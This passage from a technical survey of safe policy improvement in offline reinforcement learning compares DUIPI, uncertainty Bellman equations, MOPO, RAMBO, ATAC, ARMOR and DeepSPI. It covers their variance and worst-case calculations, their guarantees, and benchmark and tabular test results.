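The first sum carries over the uncertainty in the values of the next states. The second adds the uncertainty in the transition probabilities, which matters more when the next states have large values. The third adds the uncertainty in the rewards. For a policy that may be random, the variance of a state's value is

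σ²_v(x) = Σ_a π(a|x)² σ²_Q(x,a)

This update takes about as long as an ordinary Bellman update. Hans and Udluft justify the approximation by noting that in many problems, different state-action pairs rarely lead to the same next states, so their values are only weakly correlated. But DUIPI also ignores the covariances among the estimated transition probabilities of a single pair. These covariances can be large because the estimates must sum to one, so if one is too high, others must be too low.

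Suppose an action leads to two states with a probability of 0.5 each, estimated from 26 samples. Each probability has a variance of 0.5·0.5/25 = 0.01. Both states are worth exactly 10, the rewards are zero and γ = 0.9. The action is then worth 9 whatever the probabilities are, so its true uncertainty is zero. DUIPI computes

σ² = (0.9·10)²·0.01 + (0.9·10)²·0.01 = 1.62

and gives σ ≈ 1.27. The full method includes the covariance of −0.01 between the two probabilities, which cancels the total exactly.

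If the states are worth 10 and −10 instead, DUIPI again gives 1.27, but the correct σ is 1.8. The result therefore depends on the zero point of the values. In a process that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it changes DUIPI's variances and may change the policy it selects.

DUIPI also treats a recurring error as a new one each time, which makes σ too small. The two mistakes can offset each other. For the half-active customer, DUIPI makes the error from one update about 14 times too large but accumulates it too slowly, and ends with a σ of 0.29 instead of the correct 0.21. Correcting only the single-update error would give about 0.02.

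The 2010 chapter by Schneegass and colleagues reports a case in which DUIPI's σ was too small to be useful. They set ξ below zero so that the algorithm would explore uncertain actions. The test problem was RiverSwim, where an attempt to swim upstream often leaves the swimmer in the same place. Over 5,000 steps, the full method collected a total reward of 2.59 million and DUIPI only 0.62 million, because DUIPI often settled for the small reward downstream. A variant, DUIPI-QM, includes the ξσ term in the action values at every update and reached 3.16 million. Its values are no longer estimates of the return, and with negative ξ they can grow without limit unless |ξ| is small. The variant resembles the penalized updates of the previous section, with a bonus in place of the penalty.

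### Where the initial variances come from

Both methods need variances for the estimated transition probabilities. The frequentist choice is

σ²_P = P̂(1 − P̂) / (N − 1)

This formula fails for very small samples. If an action leads to the same next state twice in two attempts, P̂ = 1 and the variance is zero, so the method treats the outcome as certain. For the single lucky telephone call from the first section, the formula gives 0/0.

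The Bayesian alternative starts from a Dirichlet distribution, which amounts to adding α imaginary observations of every possible next state. If A(x′) is the number of real and imaginary observations of x′, and A is their total, then

P̂(x′) = A(x′)/A and σ²_P(x′) = A(x′)(A − A(x′)) / (A²(A + 1))

Suppose a call has only two possible outcomes and α = 1. After one success, the estimated chance of winning the customer back is 2/3, so the call is worth 6.7 with σ = 2.4. The reminder is worth 5 with σ = 0.16. The retailer keeps the reminder if ξ is above about 0.76.

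With many states, the choice of α matters more. After two identical observations in a model with 25 states, α = 1 gives the observed next state a probability of 11%, because the imaginary observations outnumber the real ones. The σ is only 6 percentage points, which reflects confidence in the prior. With α = 0, the probability is 100% and σ is zero, as in the frequentist version. Hans and Udluft consider both settings unreasonable for most applications. They recommend α = m/|X|, where m is the number of next states one expects an action to have. For m = 4, this gives a probability of 36% with a σ of 18 points.

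### Archery, gas turbines and Wet-Chicken

The archery problem of Schneegass and colleagues has 25 states, one for each place on a target where an archer can aim. The archer can move the aim or shoot. The chance of a hit falls from 50% in the centre to 6% in the corners. In the stochastic version, moves go wrong a quarter of the time. The data come from short episodes of random actions, which seldom reach the edge. If the archer shoots once from each of the 16 edge positions, the chance of at least one hit is about 95%. A method that estimates a position's hit rate from that single shot may then produce a policy that always aims there.

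The table gives the average reward over 50 trials with frequentist estimates. The best possible policy earns 0.31.

| Observations | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 | ξ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 2,500 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

With 500 observations, ξ = 1 raises the average reward by almost half compared with ignoring uncertainty, but ξ = 5 lowers it to 0.04. The best ξ also depends on the amount of data. ξ = 2 is one of the two best settings with 2,500 observations, but it loses almost two thirds of the reward with 100.

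The gas turbine problem was less sensitive to large values of ξ. Schneegass and colleagues divided the turbine's continuous states into 256, 625 or 1,296 cells and estimated each model from 10,000 observations. With 256 cells and frequentist estimates, the average reward rose from 0.736 at ξ = 0 to 0.855 at ξ = 5. A reference controller earned 0.53, and the best neural-network method earned 0.861 with ten times as much data. With 625 cells, the reward peaked at 0.833 at ξ = 3 and fell to 0.815 at ξ = 5. The model with 1,296 cells did best at ξ = 0 and the one with 256 cells did best at ξ = 5, so the best number of cells depends on ξ.

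Hans and Udluft compared DUIPI with the full method on a two-dimensional version of Wet-Chicken, the boat and waterfall problem. The table shows how long each method took to compute one policy.

| River | Full-covariance method | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 5.61 s | 0.002 s |
| 10×10 | about 1,100 s | 0.034 s |
| 20×20 | not feasible | 1.61 s |

On the 10×10 river, DUIPI was about 32,000 times as fast, though some of its policies were not as good. In another test, Hans and Udluft computed 10,000 policies per setting, each from 40,000 observations. Setting ξ to 0.5 raised the average reward and reduced the number of poor policies. At ξ = 1 there were even fewer poor policies, but the average was lower. A high ξ did harm when data were scarce, because random exploration had mostly covered the low-reward start of the river and the policy tended to keep the agent there.

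These experiments used σ to choose actions. The thesis *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control* (Hans, 2014) also used it to choose among finished policies without running them. Hans computed 25 archery policies, each from a separate set of 300 observations, and picked one. A random pick earned 0.39 on average, the policy with the highest estimated value earned 0.43, and the policy with the highest lower limit at ξ = 3 earned 0.48. In Wet-Chicken, choosing the policy with the highest estimated value was worse than choosing at random, because the most overestimated policies ranked highest.

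In a third problem, a maze with a trap that carries a large penalty, the lower limit tended to select poor policies with 1,000 or 2,000 observations per policy. The shortest route passes next to the trap, and if the data contain no accidental fall, the estimates give that route a high value. Hans used α = 0.01, which adds little uncertainty about events absent from the data.

### What the lower limit does not guarantee

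The probabilities attached to ξ are based on a normal distribution. For an arbitrary distribution with the same mean and variance, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality guarantees only an 80% probability that the true value exceeds Q − 2σ. To guarantee 97.7%, ξ would have to be about 6.5. Even this calculation treats the computed mean and variance as correct, but Gaussian error propagation only approximates them.

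Hans gives an example in which the approximation is poor. He estimated a three-state model from 13 observations and found a policy with a value of 2.65 in the average model. When he evaluated the same policy in 1,000 models drawn from the posterior, its average value was 1.23, with a standard deviation of 5.7. The two values differ because a policy's value is not a linear function of the transition probabilities.

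There is no baseline in the method either, so like the RaMDP without its acceptance test, it can replace the baseline's action with a worse one whose value is better known. To judge safety, the company would need the variance of the difference between the two returns:

Var(new − baseline) = Var(new) + Var(baseline) − 2·Cov(new, baseline)

The covariance, like the regret objective, accounts for uncertainty that the two policies share. The full method could compute it by tracking the values of both policies in one vector, but DUIPI could not. Schneegass and colleagues do not use the covariances between action values when choosing actions, but list doing so as future work.

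Sampling models, as Hans did in the three-state example, avoids all three problems. The company can evaluate the new policy and the baseline in each sampled model and count how often the new one does at least as well. This fraction estimates the probability that the new policy is safe, given the data and the prior. The method requires no normal distribution or linear approximation, and with 25 states each evaluation is quick. Finding the policy that maximizes this probability is harder.

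### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, developed a similar recursion for the opposite purpose, finding uncertain actions to explore. In the discounted form that later papers use, the uncertainty Bellman equation is

U(x) = γ²w(x) + γ² Σ_{a,x′} π(a|x) P̄(x′|x,a) U(x′)

Here P̄ is the average transition model under the posterior, and w(x) is the local variance, which comes from uncertainty about the next step. The factor γ² appears because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². One can solve the equation like an ordinary Bellman equation, with w(x) in place of the reward.

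O'Donoghue and colleagues show why a method should add variances along a path instead of standard deviations. Suppose one action gives a single reward, estimated with a variance of 1. Another action leads through 10 states, whose reward estimates are independent and have a variance of 0.1 each. Both totals have a variance of 1. A method that adds standard deviations gives the second action a total of 10·√0.1 ≈ 3.2, more than three times its true standard deviation of 1. When they used the equation to guide exploration in 57 Atari games, DQN, an existing algorithm, did better in 51 of them than with its usual random exploration.

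Under their assumptions, U is an upper bound on the true variance. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found a local term that makes the equation exact. In their example, the process moves from the starting state to an uncertain state with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.7, each equally likely. The value of the uncertain state has a variance of 25, and the local variance at the start is 5.0. The earlier equation gives

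5.0 + 0.65·25 ≈ 21.3

But an error of 1 in the uncertain state's value changes the starting value by only 0.6 or 0.7, so its variance should be weighted by the square of that probability, which averages 0.425. The correct total is about 15.7, and the earlier equation overestimates it by 36%. Luis and colleagues keep the weight of 0.65 and subtract the excess from the local term, which makes that term −0.6 here.

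DUIPI also squares the probabilities, which is correct if the values of the next states are independent. If the values are positively correlated, DUIPI's sum is too small, but the uncertainty Bellman equation still gives an upper bound because its weights are larger.

Both versions of the equation assume that the process never visits the same state twice. The papers note that making a separate copy of every state for each time step satisfies this assumption. However, the copies of a state share the same unknown transition probabilities, which violates the exact result's assumption that estimates for different states are independent. Estimating each copy separately instead leaves far less data for each.

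Applying the equation to a process with repeated states can greatly understate the variance. For the half-active customer, it gives a σ of about 0.05 instead of 0.21, because it treats the same error as a new one every month. This understatement matters less for exploration, where the user can adjust the weight on σ by trial, than for a lower bound on a policy's return.

In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), the same group acknowledges that a Dirichlet prior over a table of states breaks the no-repetition assumption. The exact equation can then produce negative variances, so they replace negative local terms with zero. They also bring the equation to offline reinforcement learning, which they believe nobody had done before. Their algorithm, QU-SAC, maximizes

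Q̄ + λ√U

with a negative λ for offline data, which is the limit Q − ξσ in different notation. It uses neural networks, and in many environments the local variance that the theory prescribes was only about 0.001, too small to train on easily. QU-SAC therefore uses the disagreement among several value networks as the local term, at the cost of a looser bound.

### Newer uses of the idea

Some recent work keeps the propagation step. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) learns the uncertainty values from sequences of observed steps and uses them while planning. It notes that a learned value can be uncertain even with a perfect model, because the uncertainty depends on the data used to learn the value function. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) derives the γ² factor for independent shocks. With γ = 0.95, γ² is about 0.90, so the effective horizon for the variance is about half that for the return.

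*EUBRL* (2025) examines how fast local uncertainty falls under a Dirichlet prior. After n observations of a state-action pair, the summed variance of its transition probabilities is at most of order 1/n and at least of order 1/n². The faster rate applies when every observation has the same outcome. This is reasonable if the action is deterministic, but uncertainty also falls this quickly when a stochastic action happens to repeat the same outcome.

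A common alternative to propagating uncertainty explicitly is to train several value functions on resampled data and subtract a penalty based on how much their estimates differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach. The estimates tend to differ more where data are scarce. Training a separate network for each value function takes a lot of computation, which the paper's method is intended to reduce.

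*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retains covariances, though only among the actions in a single state. It samples many versions of the action values, computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and builds an ellipsoid around the mean. The ellipsoid's radius Υ is the smallest that contains a chosen share of the samples. If π is the vector of action probabilities, the policy's lowest value over the ellipsoid is

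πᵀμ − Υ √(πᵀΣπ)

This is again an estimated value minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The covariance matrix captures the benefit of mixing actions whose errors are independent, as in the example of the two offers. The samples determine the multiplier, so the method does not have to assume a normal distribution, but the result is only as reliable as the sampled value functions.

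## Worst-case and baseline-relative methods with function approximation

The methods described so far store a value for every state-action pair, such as a count, an error bound or a variance. This does not work for a walking robot whose state consists of joint angles and velocities. The robot practically never returns to exactly the same state, so almost every count N(x,a) is 0 or 1. For these pairs, the bound on the L1 error exceeds 2, the largest value the error can take, and baseline bootstrapping copies the baseline.

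The usual remedy is function approximation. A neural network, or some other function with adjustable parameters, predicts the outcome or value of any action in any state, so data from one state inform the predictions for similar ones. But a count of data points doesn't show how reliable a given prediction is. Some methods therefore train an ensemble of networks and estimate the error from their outputs. Others look for the worst case among all models or value functions that fit the data almost as well as the best one.

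Xie and colleagues show how large such a set of models has to be. Suppose the true model is one of |M| candidates. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the recorded transitions. For any wrong candidate, the ratio of its likelihood to the true model's is at most 1 in expectation. By Markov's inequality, this ratio reaches |M|/δ with probability at most δ/|M|. So with probability at least 1−δ, no candidate's ratio does, and the true model's log-likelihood is within log(|M|/δ) of the best one. For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, this margin is 16.8, no matter how many transitions the data contain.

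Models within the margin are accurate on average over the data, but they can be wrong about any particular state. The number of states does not appear explicitly in the margin, but the margin can still depend on it through the number of candidates. For tabular models, for example, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a margin proportional to |X|²|A|·log(1/δ). The argument also relies on realizability, the assumption that the true model is among the candidates.

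### MOPO: penalizing a learned model

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, extend the tabular reward penalty to learned models. Suppose u(x,a) bounds the distance between the learned and true next-state distributions, and c bounds the size of the values. The penalized reward is

r(x,a) − γc·u(x,a)

If u bounds the L1 distance and c = R_max/(1−γ), this is the RaMDP's reward. As in the RaMDP, the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return.

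Let ε_u(π) be the discounted sum of u along π's path in the learned model. The policy π̂ that maximizes the penalized return satisfies, for every π,

ρ(π̂,P*) ≥ ρ(π,P*) − 2γc·ε_u(π)

This bound avoids the gap in RaMDP's published bound because it uses π's trajectories in the learned model instead of the true MDP. Applied to the policy that collected the data, it limits how much worse π̂ can perform than that policy. The limit isn't zero, but it should be small because the learned model is most accurate in the states that policy visits.

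MOPO's guarantee requires a valid error bound u, which its implementation lacks. Each network in the ensemble predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward, with covariance matrix Σ_i. The penalty is λ times the size of the largest matrix. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they let the user choose λ.

This penalty measures predicted noise. The original formula does not compare the networks' mean predictions, although the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as disagreement within the ensemble. If all the networks predict little noise in a region without data, the penalty there is small even if their means differ widely. But a well-sampled action with random outcomes can get a large penalty.

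MOPO's best results came from tasks that differed from the recorded behavior. In one, the data showed a simulated two-legged "cheetah" running, and the new reward was for jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under this reward. MOPO scored 4,017, the same algorithm without a penalty 2,971, and the best model-free method 1,070. (Model-free methods learn a policy or value function directly, without a transition model.)

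The penalty did not always help. On data that mixed expert and mediocre runs of a one-legged hopper, MOPO scored 24 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. Without the penalty, it scored 56, and simple imitation of the data scored 112.

### RAMBO: training the model as an opponent

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) avoids using error estimates from neural networks because they can be unreliable. Its algorithm, RAMBO, maximizes the worst-case return over models whose squared distance from the best-fitting model, averaged over the data, stays below a limit. Because a single limit covers the whole data set, the set of models is not rectangular and the fast robust Bellman updates do not apply. The limit also does not restrict the model at state-action pairs that never appear in the data.

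RAMBO approximates the solution by alternating between two kinds of update. One improves the policy using recorded transitions and short simulated runs. The other adjusts the model ξ to reduce

λ·ρ(π,ξ) − (average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions under ξ)

To lower the return, the model update makes an outcome less likely if r + γv(x′) is above the action's current value, and more likely if it is below. Similarly, nature in the L1 problem moves probability from the best next states to the worst. The likelihood term penalizes such changes where there are data, so most of the pessimism occurs where there are none.

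The theory requires the model to stay inside the set, but RAMBO uses a fixed weight λ and never checks whether it does. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings for each data set, with λ equal to 0.0003 or 0, and reported the one that did best in the real environment. On some data sets the best setting was λ = 0, which removes the opponent.

In 2022 RAMBO had the highest total score on 12 data sets from simulated walking and running robots, with 826 points compared with 773 for the next best method. Its total was 786 when the settings were chosen without access to the environment, and 694 when the adversarial updates were removed. In mazes where a four-legged robot earned a reward only for reaching the goal, RAMBO scored 67 out of a possible 600, compared with 120 for imitation and 378 for the best model-free method.

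RAMBO's objective contains no baseline, so RAMBO can fail in the same way as the tabular max-min policy. Rigter (2022) notes in his thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, that robust optimization may sacrifice performance in most cases to improve it in an unlikely worst case. In the thesis, he also retracts the earlier claim that his method for optimum-relative regret is exact under certain assumptions.

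### ATAC: pessimism relative to the data-collecting policy

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* presents ATAC, a model-free algorithm that brings the baseline into the objective. The baseline must be the behavior policy μ, which is the policy that collected the data. The new policy π plays against a critic f, a function that assigns a value to every state-action pair. Write f(x,π) for the average of f over π's actions in state x, and E_μ for an average over the states and actions that μ produces. The algorithm solves

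max_π L(π,f_π), where f_π minimizes L(π,f) + β·B(π,f) over a class F of critics

L(π,f) = E_μ[ f(x,π) − f(x,a) ]

B(π,f) = E_μ[ ( f(x,a) − r(x,a) − γ Σ_x′ P*(x′|x,a) f(x′,π) )² ]

L is the average advantage of π's actions over the recorded ones, according to f. B measures how much f violates the Bellman equation for π. The critic makes π look as poor as possible relative to μ, and a larger β forces the critic to fit the data more closely.

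To see how L relates to the return, suppose a company follows μ for t steps and then switches to π. Delaying the switch by one step replaces one of π's actions with one of μ's. Adding up the effects of all such delays gives the performance difference lemma:

ρ(π,P*) − ρ(μ,P*) = L(π,Q_π) / (1−γ)

Here Q_π is the true action-value function of π. Suppose F contains it. Since Q_π satisfies the Bellman equation, B(π,Q_π) = 0, and therefore

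(1−γ)·[ρ(π,P*) − ρ(μ,P*)] = L(π,Q_π) + β·B(π,Q_π)
≥ L(π,f_π) + β·B(π,f_π)
≥ L(π,f_π)

The second line holds because f_π minimizes this sum, and the third because B is never negative. So L(π,f_π) is a lower bound on the improvement, apart from the factor 1−γ.

At π = μ this bound is exactly zero. The recorded actions come from μ, so f(x,μ) and f(x,a) have the same average for every f, and the critic cannot change that. If μ is among the policies that the algorithm can choose, the solution π̂ satisfies

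L(π̂,f_π̂) ≥ L(μ,f_μ) = 0

and π̂ is at least as good as μ. The argument works for every β ≥ 0. At β = 0 the critic ignores the rewards, and if F is rich enough, the best response is to imitate μ.

Absolute pessimism replaces L with a pessimistic estimate of π's own return and has no such fixed point at μ. Suppose there is a single decision and unlimited data. Action A is worth 6, action B is worth 5, and μ takes A 90% of the time. The critic's values must lie between 0 and 10.

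| β | Probability of A, relative pessimism | Probability of A, absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | any |
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 27% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% |

At β = 0, the absolute critic assigns zero to both actions, so all policies tie. At β = 0.05, it assigns zero to B if the policy takes B often. Taking B more often cannot lower that value further, while taking A less often makes the critic undervalue A less. The policy with the highest pessimistic estimate therefore takes A only 27% of the time, and the true return falls from 5.9 to 5.27. With relative pessimism, the true return never falls below 5.9.

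The results on the hopper data were similar. ATAC improved on the behavior policy for almost every β except very large ones, and in one case it did so for β from 0.01 to 10. Absolute pessimism improved on the behavior policy only within a narrow range of β.

### What ATAC's guarantee assumes

With N recorded transitions, the new policy can fall below μ by an amount of order

V/(1−γ)·√(d/N) + βV²d/((1−γ)N) + (optimization error)

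where V is the largest possible value and d measures the size of the critic and policy classes. The shortfall disappears with more data only if β grows more slowly than N, which is why very large values of β can fail.

The critic class must contain the action values of every policy under consideration, and the policy class must contain μ. The second condition probably fails for human demonstrations, because people may act on more than the current state. In a task where a robot hand moves a ball, the demonstrations scored 86 and ATAC scored 0.1. No other offline method in the comparison scored above 0.5.

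The theory also requires a policy update that performs almost as well, over many rounds, as the best fixed policy would have. Efficient updates have been proven to do this only for linear functions and a particular class of policies. In practice, ATAC trains neural networks by gradient descent, with a learning rate 1,000 times higher for the critic than for the policy. It returns the final policy, although the theorem applies to a random mixture of all the policies from training.

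### Avoiding the search over models

The exact regret objective is NP-hard because it requires finding one model that is bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. ATAC never computes the baseline's return in an alternative model, because the lemma needs only the new policy's action values, averaged over states that the baseline visits. Those states are already in the data. If the critic is a table or a linear function, L is linear in f and B is quadratic, so finding the worst critic for a given policy is a convex problem, but it is not convex with neural networks.

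In exchange, ATAC can only protect the policy that collected the data. The worst critic also might not be the value function of any model consistent with the data. The lower bound may therefore be too low, and ATAC can miss improvements that the exact objective would find.

### ARMOR: any baseline, with models again

ARMOR, the model-based successor, removes the restriction on the baseline. It maximizes the worst-case improvement over the baseline across the models within the likelihood margin. This is the objective of Petrik and colleagues with a different uncertainty set, and their safety proof still applies. If the set contains the true model and the policy class contains the baseline, the exact solution is at least as good as the baseline, and widening the margin does not change this.

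In the earlier example with five cells in a row, the baseline goes right, but the data contain no information about going right. Some models in the set put a large reward on the right. A policy that goes left would do much worse than the baseline in those models, so ARMOR copies the baseline and goes right.

Model-based methods again require a hard search over models. Bhardwaj and colleagues approximate this search by gradient descent, training one model and two critics to make the baseline look better than the new policy while still fitting the data. They warn that the guarantee fails if the search stops far from the worst model, because a harmful policy can then appear safe.

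Even an exact solution cannot guarantee an improvement over some baselines. If the company's current policy is optimal in some model in the set, no other policy does better in that model, so no policy has a positive worst-case improvement. The same is true if the baseline is the max-min policy, because a policy that beat it in every model would have a higher worst-case return, which no policy has. Xie and colleagues show that ARMOR's own output is another such baseline, so running the method repeatedly does not produce further guaranteed gains.

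Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the guarantee on 14 data sets from mediocre policies or human demonstrations, with a near-expert baseline that took actions outside the data. ARMOR's confidence interval overlapped the baseline's in 9 cases and lay entirely above it in 5. An overlap is weak evidence of safety, because noisy results also produce one. The new policy also added a learned correction to the baseline's action, which made it easier to stay close to the baseline.

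### Benchmark results from 2020 to 2023

All four methods used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots. The table shows scores averaged over three robots. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "replay" data from the whole process of training it, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of medium and expert runs.

| Method | Medium | Replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
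| Data-collecting policy | 49 | 19 | 71 |
| MOPO | 39 | 59 | 25 |
| RAMBO | 86 | 84 | 82 |
| ATAC | 76 | 81 | 107 |
| ARMOR | 82 | 78 | 103 |

The scores come from several papers, so small differences mean little. MOPO scored lower on average than the data-collecting policy on two of the three kinds of data. RAMBO was better on average, but on the medium-expert data for one robot it scored 68, while the data-collecting policy scored 83. ATAC and ARMOR scored higher than the data-collecting policy on all nine data sets, as their objectives are meant to ensure.

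These results overstate what a company with only its logs could expect, because both RAMBO and ATAC used settings chosen by running policies in the simulator. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) still describes this as common practice and follows it. ATAC's guarantee suggests the more cautious procedure of deploying a policy trained with β = 0 and raising β gradually until performance drops, but this requires some access to the real environment.

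### Later work on penalties and adversarial models

Research since 2025 has focused on the weaknesses of these methods. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that poor uncertainty estimates often make penalty methods perform badly. It treats the transition model as a random variable and includes this uncertainty in the policy's objective. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) continues the adversarial approach, using weights that adapt during training.

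Ensembles require more computation as models get larger. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses diffusion models that predict whole trajectories, for which training several copies would take too much computation. It therefore penalizes rewards with an uncertainty measure that does not need an ensemble.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested a MOPO-style penalty on a simulated four-legged robot. Policies trained without the penalty earned more reward in the learned model but visited more uncertain states. A larger penalty weight λ lowered the predicted reward and brought it closer to the reward in the simulator. The paper's improved method of training the model made no clear difference to the resulting policies.

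### Deep SPI: safe improvement during online learning

Delgrange and colleagues extend safe policy improvement to learned world models, but in an online setting. In their algorithm, DeepSPI, the baseline is the agent's current policy, and the agent collects new data after every update. DeepSPI therefore does not solve the problem for a company that has only a fixed set of logs.

A world model here consists of an encoder, which compresses observations such as images into simpler states, and a model of the transitions and rewards between these states. An aggressive policy update can send the agent to regions where the model is wrong because the current policy rarely visits them. It can also make a previously harmless simplification harmful. Suppose the encoder treats two states as identical because the current policy earns the same return in both. If a different action yields a high return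 in one and is disastrous in the other, a new policy that takes this action in one will take it in both.

The theory therefore limits how much each action's probability can change. Let D be the largest factor by which any probability rises. If D is below 1/γ, the true improvement is at least the improvement in the world model minus

ζ = T·( L_R/γ + K·L_P )·[ 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1−γ) ]

where T is the average episode length, L_R and L_P are the model's average reward and transition errors under the current policy, and K depends on how smoothly the model's rewards and transitions vary. These averages replace the error bounds for individual state-action pairs, and the agent can estimate them from its own data.

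The permitted steps are small. With γ = 0.95, one step can raise an action's probability from 10% to at most about 10.5%. The bound is also loose. Even with D = 1.03, 100-step episodes, a perfect transition model and an average reward error of 0.001, ζ is about 7.

DeepSPI does not strictly enforce the limit. It uses the objective of PPO, an online algorithm that removes the incentive for large changes in action probabilities, and subtracts the model's errors from the estimated advantage of each action. In a small maze built to show the encoder problem, PPO treated the two critical states as one and scored about 4.8, while DeepSPI separated them and scored about 8. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI did better overall than both standard PPO and PPO with an added world model. A variant that trained its policy only on imagined trajectories had a lower median score than both baselines.

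## How conservative and how reliable the methods are

Ranking the tabular methods by the improvement each guarantees from the same data gives a different order than ranking them by how their policies perform in tests.

### The order of guaranteed improvement

For any uncertainty set Ξ, Petrik and colleagues prove that

max_π min_ξ [ ρ(π,ξ) − ρ(π_B,ξ) ]
≥ max_π min_ξ ρ(π,ξ) − max_ξ ρ(π_B,ξ)
≥ max_π ρ̃(π) − max_ξ ρ(π_B,ξ)

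The first line is the improvement that the exact regret objective guarantees. The second and third lines are the guarantees of the robust MDP and the RaMDP, each with the 2016 acceptance test. If either guarantee is negative, that method fails the test and the company keeps the baseline, for a guaranteed improvement of zero. The first line is never negative, so the order still holds once the tests are included.

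The first inequality holds because the second line allows a different model for each policy. The second holds because a policy's return in the RaMDP is never higher than its worst-case return over Ξ.

The methods can guarantee very different improvements. With 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the baseline in the earlier customer example returns between 7.4 and 11.6. If the best alternative earns 6 more in every model, the regret objective guarantees the full 6. The robust MDP guarantees only the alternative's lowest return minus the baseline's highest, which is 13.4 − 11.6 = 1.8. The RaMDP guarantees no improvement, because it deducts at least 85 from every return at this sample size and its test fails.

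A method with a weaker guarantee may still find the better policy. In the earlier example with policies A and B, the max-min policy returned 1 more than the regret policy in one of the two models.

DUIPI cannot be ranked in this order because it does not use Ξ, and how conservative it is depends on the ξ that the user chooses. For the same customer, whose estimated return is 9.5, DUIPI's lower limit is 8.9 at ξ = 2 and 7.2 at ξ = 8. The robust MDP's 7.4 is between these two values.

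The same applies to the reward penalty with a tuned coefficient κ. In this example, this penalty deducts about 0.63κ. It is less pessimistic than the robust MDP below κ ≈ 3.3 and equals the full RaMDP penalty at κ ≈ 134. The approximate regret algorithm is also outside the order, because its value is an upper bound on what the exact objective could guarantee.

The table compares the methods, with baseline bootstrapping in the last row. "Safe" means safe whenever Ξ contains the true model.

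| Method | Objective | Guarantee | Needs the baseline policy? | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated model | Highest estimated return | No safety guarantee | No | Ordinary MDP | Chooses actions with a few lucky samples |
| Robust MDP with test | Highest worst-case return | Safe | For the test | Robust MDP, polynomial time | Test rejects every new policy |
| Exact baseline regret | Highest worst-case improvement | Safe | Yes | NP-hard | Too slow to solve exactly |
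| Approximate regret | Same, ignoring errors in the baseline's transitions | None without a test | Yes | Robust MDP | Undervalues a baseline action that was unlucky in the data |
| RaMDP with test | Highest return after the full penalty | Safe | For the test | Ordinary MDP, plus the test | Penalty exceeds any possible return |
| RaMDP with tuned κ | Highest return after a smaller penalty | None | No | Ordinary MDP, plus tuning | Unsafe with strong baselines and little data |
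| DUIPI | Estimated value minus ξσ | Approximate, assumes normal errors | No | Close to an ordinary MDP | Misjudges the variance |
| Baseline bootstrapping | Highest estimated return, copying the baseline at rare pairs | Shortfall of at most ζ with probability 1−δ | Yes, or an estimate of it | Ordinary MDP | Misses improvements at rare pairs |

### The 2016 tests

Petrik and colleagues compared four methods on two problems of their own design: solving the estimated model, the robust MDP and the RaMDP, each with its acceptance test, and the approximate regret algorithm. They did not solve the exact regret objective, so the experiments do not test the method that ranks highest in the proved order.

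The first problem models customers using a website as a grid of 36 states with four actions. The 12 columns are stages of the visit, and the 3 rows are conditions such as the customer's satisfaction. The reward depends only on the column. It rises from −1 to 3, falls to −3 and then rises to 5 in the last column, so a customer moving right passes through losses before reaching the most profitable stages.

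Two of the actions move the customer left or right, but they fail 90% of the time in the first row, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. After a failure, the customer lands in a random column. The baseline is the best policy for someone who ignores the rows, so it isn't designed to move customers out of the first row, where the company has little control over them.

The researchers collected data with random actions and averaged the results over 40 runs. They reported the improvements only in plots. With few samples, the approximate regret algorithm clearly beat the other three methods and improved on the baseline. Solving the estimated model could give policies much worse than the baseline, especially with few samples. RaMDP was extremely conservative.

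The robust MDP and the RaMDP could not improve anything at first because the error function was too large. For 36 states and δ = 0.05, it exceeds its maximum useful value of 2 until a state-action pair has about 17 samples, which takes about 2,400 transitions in total if the data are spread evenly across the pairs. Until then, Ξ contains every possible model, and no policy can pass either test.

In the second problem, a company buys and sells electricity with a battery that wears out as it charges and discharges. The state consists of the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the electricity price, which has ten levels. The company knows the physics of the battery, so only the price movements are uncertain. The baseline is the optimal policy for a simplified version of the problem with three price levels. Low prices are common in the data and high prices are rare, so the uncertainty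 varies greatly between states.

Over five runs, the approximate regret algorithm did best at most sample sizes. RaMDP had no realistic chance of accepting a policy here because the discount factor is 0.9999. An error of e at every step therefore lowers the adjusted return by about 10⁸·e·R_max, while returns differ by at most 2·10⁴·R_max. Under the published formula, the test could not accept any policy until the company had about 600 million observations of each price level.

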